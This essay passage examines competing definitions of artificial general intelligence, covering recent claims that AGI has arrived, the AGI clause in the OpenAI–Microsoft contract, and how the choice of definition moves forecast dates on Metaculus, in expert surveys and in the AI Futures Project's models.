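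They also discount AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models mainly recombined known techniques very fast. That explanation may get harder to defend, because in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Independent mathematicians still had to check it.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

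In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls a very unusual measure of AGI. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved. According to R&D World, he was thinking of an agent that makes a viral app briefly worth a billion dollars before it fades. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. If an agent produced one hit app, that would be weak evidence of general intelligence, because a single product can make a fortune by luck.

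On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra, this time without giving a definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but outsiders can't check it without a definition. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call shortly before the post, Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived "for certain tasks", a qualification that nearly contradicts the word "general".

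Brockman was more cautious. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters at Astra's launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "blurry". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but he now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

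Brockman had come closer to a definition in the spring, when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be uneven, but with a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* collects OpenAI's own figures, which allow a rough check. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. The three tests don't share a scale, but a system that scores 41.4% on office workflows doesn't seem to have the minimum competence he described.

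Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He may well be right, and such failures would show that Astra doesn't match people at everything, but several definitions of AGI require success only at most tasks.

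Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* article, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of switching to a stricter standard. Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks definition, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, some of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra, since the bet dates from 2024, before the Hendrycks definition and long before Astra. Still, Forrester's complaint shows that a critic with two standards can easily choose the stricter one.

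### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal, compared Astra's public results with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. It began by noting that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

The older proposals test for very different things. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. The society also included the ten tasks from the bet between Marcus and Brundage, who had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

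The society found evidence for Astra on several dimensions of general intelligence, including reasoning, computer use and science, but no direct evaluation on others. It could cite only earlier GPT models' results on Turing's test and the Lovelace Test. A new model usually keeps its predecessor's skills, but nobody can be sure without testing it.

The society itself gives a reason for caution here. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. People who add together what several systems can do may credit one product with a generality that no single system has.

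### Which definitions current systems meet

The next table uses results for Astra where they exist and results for older systems otherwise. "Not tested" means the published evidence isn't enough to decide.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's test, in a five-minute version | Met | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues | Met | Models converse well and solve expert problems in several fields |
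| Morris and colleagues, level 1 (Emerging) | Met | ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, level 2 (Competent) | Not tested | Nobody has fixed the list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met by GPT-5; newer models not tested | GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not tested | They scored no real system |
| Legg and Hutter | Not tested | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no pass mark |
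| ARC Prize | Not tested | Astra learns small games efficiently, but the definition covers any skill a person can learn |
| OpenAI's charter | Not tested | Astra's results don't compare it with workers across most of the economy |
| METR | Not met | OpenAI's research system needed human help in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Not tested | Astra's published results are about software, not kitchens |
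| Zhu and BIGAI | Not tested | BIGAI's rankings leave out its autonomy test |
| Roli and colleagues | Not met | There is no clear case of a system choosing its own final goals |
| Fridman's billion-dollar business | Not tested | Huang described an imaginary app |

Before OpenAI released Astra, other models had already met all three definitions marked "met". Under those definitions AGI arrived in 2023, 2025 or early 2026, so Huang can't use them to show that it arrived with Astra. Nobody has shown that AGI has arrived under the other definitions.

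Most of the remaining entries are "not tested", and researchers could change several of them fairly quickly. Google DeepMind or an outside body could choose the tasks for level 2 and test models on them, and BIGAI could run its autonomy test on current models. OpenAI could also do more to test its models against its own charter. TechRepublic points out that the launch results left out one of the company's benchmarks of economically valuable work.

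### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence to use only the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it, using the definition in the company's charter.

This gave the two companies opposite interests, because OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could lose access to the most valuable product. This conflict also helps to explain why they reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, so that threshold would be less likely to cause a years-long dispute than the phrase "most economically valuable work".

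In October 2025 the companies announced new terms:

- A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

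OpenAI's board could no longer cut Microsoft off by its own vote, but a verdict from the panel would still have affected large sums of money. The panel would have had to decide what the charter's definition meant before applying it, which is the problem shown in the table above.

The contractual trigger now seems to be gone. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer says he thinks AGI is finally out of the Microsoft agreement. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman described AGI as part of the company's mission and no longer as a contractual trigger. Under the original clause, an announcement from OpenAI's president that "we're there" could have started a legal fight, but in September 2026 he could say it to reporters as a personal opinion.

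### The case for dropping the term

Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Several researchers think that the term does harm, which would be a stronger reason to abandon it.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes six traps, two of which come from vagueness. People who use the same word think they share a goal when they don't, and a vague goal encourages bad science because nobody can say what result would count against a claim. Huang and Brockman, for example, seemed to agree about Astra, but neither gave a definition, so it isn't clear what they agreed on.

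Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think the term hides choices about values by making "intelligence" seem purely technical. It lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, because a general system is supposed to do everything. They add that a goal can become dominant through money and fashion rather than merit, and that the pursuit of AGI leaves many communities and academic fields without a say. They recommend setting more specific and varied goals, and involving more people in choosing them.

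A precise definition would deal with the first two problems but not the others. If everyone adopted the Hendrycks test, companies might still try to raise their scores without asking who would benefit. But people would have the same complaint about any goal that attracted so much money, whatever it was called.

Marcus suggests that AGI may not be the right goal, at least for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules and shows what a specific goal can achieve. But a field that had funded only specific goals might have missed language models, which have many uses and don't need a separate system for each.

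In "AGI is not a milestone" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold for AI would have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. A hospital can't use a new AI system until it has checked the system's safety, retrained its staff and settled who is liable for mistakes, which takes years whether or not somebody has declared AGI. So a business or government would learn little about what to do from the news that AGI had arrived.

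This seems right about most of the economy, but some thresholds do have immediate consequences. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, it restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users. The company acted because of one dangerous ability that it had defined in advance, and it didn't need to decide whether Astra was an AGI. The example supports replacing one vague threshold with several specific ones.

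Yann LeCun objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that it seems general to us only because we don't notice the problems we can't think about. Someone who can recognise a friend's face at once but can't hold ten digits in mind has a brain suited to particular tasks. On this view, "human-level AI" might be a sensible goal, but calling it "general" would overstate how broad human intelligence is.

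Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Something can be general without being able to do everything. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is general, but it doesn't settle how broad a system's abilities must be, which is where definitions of AGI differ.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists already use "general intelligence" as a technical term for *g*, the factor at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The paper calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. But adopting *g* wouldn't justify keeping the term "AGI", because *g* comes from comparing many members of a population, and judging one machine requires a different kind of evidence.

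### AGI as a direction

A vague word can still be useful if people use it to describe a direction of progress rather than a threshold. A finance minister can work for economic development without knowing when her country will become "developed", because she can tell that a new railway helps and a famine doesn't. Similarly, AI researchers can say that a system that learns new games from scratch is more general than one that only plays chess, without agreeing on where AGI begins.

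According to Musser, the term AGI was in its early years a banner for researchers who wanted to build broadly capable machines when most of the field had given up on that goal. Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines then was taken for "a nutcase". These researchers needed a name for their shared goal more than a threshold for reaching it, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

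Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that a direction also needs to be the right one, and that a popular goal draws people away from others. That is a fair objection to making AGI the whole field's main goal, but it isn't a reason for researchers who want broad systems to stop using the term among themselves.

The term AGI becomes a problem when someone attaches a consequence to reaching it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. A contract, law or safety rule needs conditions that an outsider can check, such as a date, a test score or a particular dangerous ability. Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should also name the definition they are using and the test result that meets it, so that others can check the claim.

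## How the definition changes the forecast date

A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without a definition of AGI, and so does a claim that it is already here. Published median dates, by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist, range from 2027 to 2098. AGI already exists under the definition that Chen and colleagues defended in *Nature*.

Adding a requirement to a definition can delay the forecast date but never bring it forward, because any system that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI will do non-physical work at an expert level by 2035. If that happens, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI will also have general household skills by then. She therefore gives both a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). Her median date is 2035 if AGI requires only non-physical work, but later if it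 also requires housework.

How much later her date becomes depends on how much she expects expert AI to help robotics. Someone who expects it to solve robotics quickly might use 95% instead of 40%. His chance for both would then be 47.5%, so including housework would hardly change his date. Two people can therefore agree on a definition and still disagree about how many years each requirement adds to the forecast.

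Changing the definition of AGI can add or remove only the requirements that are part of what the term means. If a machine had to learn with a body before it could become a good scientist, that would delay even a machine meant only for desk work, under a definition that didn't mention bodies. Testing requirements affect when people can confirm that they have an AGI, which may be later than when somebody builds one.

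The rule also applies only to one person's beliefs at one time. An optimist can give an earlier date for a hard definition than a pessimist gives for an easy one.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Its less demanding question about general AI is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early copy was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly", so a reader could have mistaken its forecast for the date of AGI itself. Metaculus also has a harder question about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria.

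| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| **Language and knowledge** | Score 90% on puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to | Average 90% on a test of many fields of expertise, with at least 75% in each |
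| **Mathematics or programming** | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| **Practical task** | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

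Both questions require a single system that can do all the tasks and is integrated enough to explain its own answers. Neither requires it to choose its own goals. Only the general question requires robotics, and one successful demonstration of assembling the car is enough, even if the robot can't do other physical work, such as cooking.

The later date can't be due to robotics alone, because the general question also has a tougher conversation test and adds tests of expert knowledge and programming. A typical college-educated person could easily meet the criteria for weakly general AI, whereas the criteria for general AI need only be achievable by some humans.

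The general question leaves out the weak question's video game and SAT requirements, so a system could in principle meet the general question's criteria and fail the weak question's, which are supposedly easier. The SAT requirement allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, and a developer that trained on much of the web might be unable to guarantee that. In the Turing tests, a judge might expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. Some of the delay in either forecast may therefore have little to do with intelligence.

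The median dates have changed considerably while the criteria have stayed the same.

| When people made the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| About October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The last row comes from a Metaculus list that is hard to date exactly. Most of the fall in the forecast date for general AI came after February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* still recorded April 2033. The gap between the two questions shrank by almost half in about a year, so the forecasters must have changed their minds about how soon systems would meet the criteria.

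*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites another Metaculus forecast, which puts a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. That was close to the July date for general AI. Robotics being the main obstacle would explain this, but the dates could also be close by coincidence, and looking after a home is a very different job from building a model car. Metaculus could find out how much robotics affects the general AI forecast by asking the same forecasters that question without the model-car requirement.

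Similar forecasters using the same criteria can still give different dates if some report an average and others a median. Traders on Manifold have put the expected year for general AI at about 2036. This is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival can make it years later than the median. For example, a forecaster who sees a 60% chance of 2030 and a 40% chance of 2050 has a median of 2030 but an average of 2038.

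### A panel's forecast for non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them in April and May about a commercially available AI that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
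- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition doesn't require a body. "Every" means that a single occupation machines couldn't do could delay AGI, even if they had taken over nearly all other office work. Psychotherapy and diplomacy count as mainly non-physical, so the system would need excellent social skills. It would also have to work unsupervised and choose subgoals, as good managers do, but its employer could set the final goals.

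The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert put the chance at 80%. The institute then asked for the likely year if that happened, and the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Leaving out the 20% chance that AGI never happens makes the forecast date earlier. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of ever happening and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050, her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. That overall chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those years puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

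Requiring the panel to agree could also delay the date. If a system met the definition in 2045 but half of the panel remained unconvinced until 2048, the forecast date would be 2048. The panel could instead agree too early if it mistook impressive demonstrations for expert work in every occupation.

The same panel gave a far earlier date for a narrower ability. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups therefore put AGI about twenty years after this milestone. Because the same groups answered both questions at the same time, this is good evidence that the choice of milestone can change the forecast date a great deal.

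The panel may have been too cautious about software. The median expert predicted that, at the end of 2026, the longest tasks an AI could complete with an 80% success rate would take a person 3.4 hours. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, published before the survey closed, was already 3 hours and 6 minutes. But faster progress in software doesn't necessarily mean equally fast progress in automating the last few professions.

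### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It asks some of them when unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance.

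| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and those for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

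The researchers expect full automation of occupations to come decades later than AI that can do every task, which is odd because the two questions describe almost the same ability. A dentist's job consists of tasks such as examining teeth, drilling them and reassuring a nervous patient. If machines could do every one of these better and more cheaply than people, they could do the job. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than AI that can do every task, and it might come earlier, since some tasks don't belong to any occupation.

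*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to economic deployment. Adoption often takes a long time, but the definition requires only that such machines *could* be built. If a hospital kept its human surgeons for fifty years after a better machine became possible, the date would not change. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, and so answered a different question from the one they were asked.

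The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers expect people to have AI that is better at everything and then leave it unused for generations. Probably few of them do. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. The word "task" may suggest a problem with a clear answer, and "occupation" a nurse or a judge, whose work involves trust and responsibility. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

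The forecast date also depends on how the answers are analysed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers to the two questions and gets a median of 2073. A newspaper could therefore have reported the same researchers' forecast as 2047, 2073 or 2116. Pooling uses everyone's answers but hides the contradiction between the two sets.

The fall in the forecast date from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret than the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because AI Impacts used the same definition for both dates. But the newer forecast is already out of date as a measure of what researchers think. AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The respondents hadn't seen GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra or Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

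According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent its survey to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the most advanced AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Including them might have made the forecast date earlier, though people who build a technology can also be too optimistic about it.

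### An automated coder

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called an "automated coder". An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system might be poor at law or medicine and have no body, so it might not count as AGI under any of the broader definitions.

In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, the group's preferred method starts with how much AI speeds up software engineers. If *U* is the present speed-up, *U*\* is the speed-up at which an automated coder arrives, and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, then:

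months remaining = d × log₂[(U\* − 1) / (U − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now doubles engineers' speed, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The group's full model can give an earlier date because it allows AI to accelerate AI research.

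The forecast date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR suspected these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the excess would have to double almost nine times, and the same formula would give a date in 2030. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, but they may overestimate how much AI helps them.

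Kokotajlo also compared real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He became more confident because his other methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since he chose the important numbers in each method himself. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that supported their existing views.

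His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious. He got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model, then lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model might have left out.

All these dates assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. If a government restricted training, or a company paused it for safety, AGI could arrive later than forecast, but the delay would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, by contrast, requires a commercial product, so a ban on selling the system could delay when the definition is met.

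AI Futures uses "AGI" for a later stage, when an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include coding, so AGI can't arrive before an automated coder if the automated coder needs only part of the same coding skill. But the extra requirements might add little time if automated coders made AI research much faster. Halstead's adjustments reflect this uncertainty by limiting the interval between the two stages to two years in some simulations and setting no upper limit in others.

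### The forecasts side by side

A more recent personal forecast, from the Anthropic researcher Tao Lin, is also very early. In an interview reported in autumn 2026 by Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, he expected "broadly superhuman AI" by about the end of 2027, meaning systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, including politics and filmmaking. He thought physical labour would take longer to replace because companies would have to improve robots and then build billions of them. Building billions of robots would delay the replacement of workers, but it would not delay AGI under a definition that required only one capable robot.

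Zhu and BIGAI don't seem to have given a date for AGI at the level of a human adult, so the table lists their definition without one. The closest forecast is that Tong Tong would match a six-year-old cognitively by late 2025.

| Definition | Body? | Social skill? | Autonomy? | Median date | Who forecast it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | No | Not specified | Unsupervised coding, probably with its own subgoals | Mid-2027 to early 2028, if nothing slows progress | Kokotajlo, August 2026 |
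| Weakly general AI | No | Conversation | Learns a game within a given goal | September 2027 | About 1,800 Metaculus users, about October 2026 |
| Broadly superhuman AI | No | Yes, for fields such as politics | Not specified | About the end of 2027 | Lin, autumn 2026 |
| General AI | Yes, to assemble a model | A two-hour conversation | Unsupervised assembly | November 2030 | About 1,900 Metaculus users, about October 2026 |
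| Better at every task | Yes, for physical tasks | Yes | Works unaided | 2042 | Published AI researchers, December 2024 |
| Better in every mainly non-physical job | No | Yes | Unsupervised work and subgoals | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 |
| Better in every occupation | Yes, for physical work | Yes | Works unaided | 2098 | Published AI researchers, December 2024 |
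| Zhu and BIGAI's AGI | Yes, though it can be virtual | Yes | Finds its own tasks from its values | None given | |

Kokotajlo's entry is a range based on his comparison with *AI 2027*, not a survey median. The entries on social skill and autonomy also involve some interpretation, because most forecasters don't mention these traits explicitly. For example, a system that did every job would have to negotiate with people and console them, so a definition that covers every job implies social skill even if it doesn't mention it.

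None of the forecasts with a date requires a system to choose its own final goals, so they don't predict when AGI will arrive under Roli and colleagues' definition. They also don't set an earliest date for AGI under Zhu's definition. His agent must find its own tasks in a home or a community, but it needn't outperform the best tenth of professionals, so it could arrive before or after a machine that outperforms them.

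### Definitions and beliefs about progress

Definitions explain part of the spread in forecast dates. The clearest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date moved by twenty years when the question changed from day-long software tasks to every mainly non-physical job. The latest forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are a little over three years apart, and robotics probably accounts for only part of that gap.

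Forecasts still vary widely when the definition stays the same. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved about 13 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in its experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Across all its questions, each accounts for roughly half of the total. The experts answered identical questions, so different definitions can't explain the variation, except where people read the same words differently. The result doesn't show how much definitions contribute to the variation across the whole table, because the people in the table didn't all answer the same questions.

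The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date for AGI (2050) than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed (2042), even though the experts' definition was easier to meet. The researchers had to consider every task, including physical ones, and machines that were cheaper than people. The experts considered only jobs that are mainly non-physical, and the machine could cost five times as much as a person. Their date should also have been earlier because they answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress, and because their median left out the possibility that AGI wouldn't arrive this century. The two groups may have had different beliefs about progress, or the wording may have led them to imagine different things. The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations shows that wording alone can have an even larger effect.

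Lin's forecast and the panel's are a better example of a disagreement about progress. Both concern broad, expert-level work that needs no body. Lin sets a higher standard of skill but applies it to "almost every" field, while the panel's definition covers "every" occupation. He expects such a system more than twenty years before the median expert does. The word "every" may explain some of that difference, since AI could take a long time to master a few difficult professions. But a forecaster who thought AI was about to surpass the best people in almost every field would be unlikely to expect the remaining jobs to take until 2050, unless she also expected progress to then slow dramatically.
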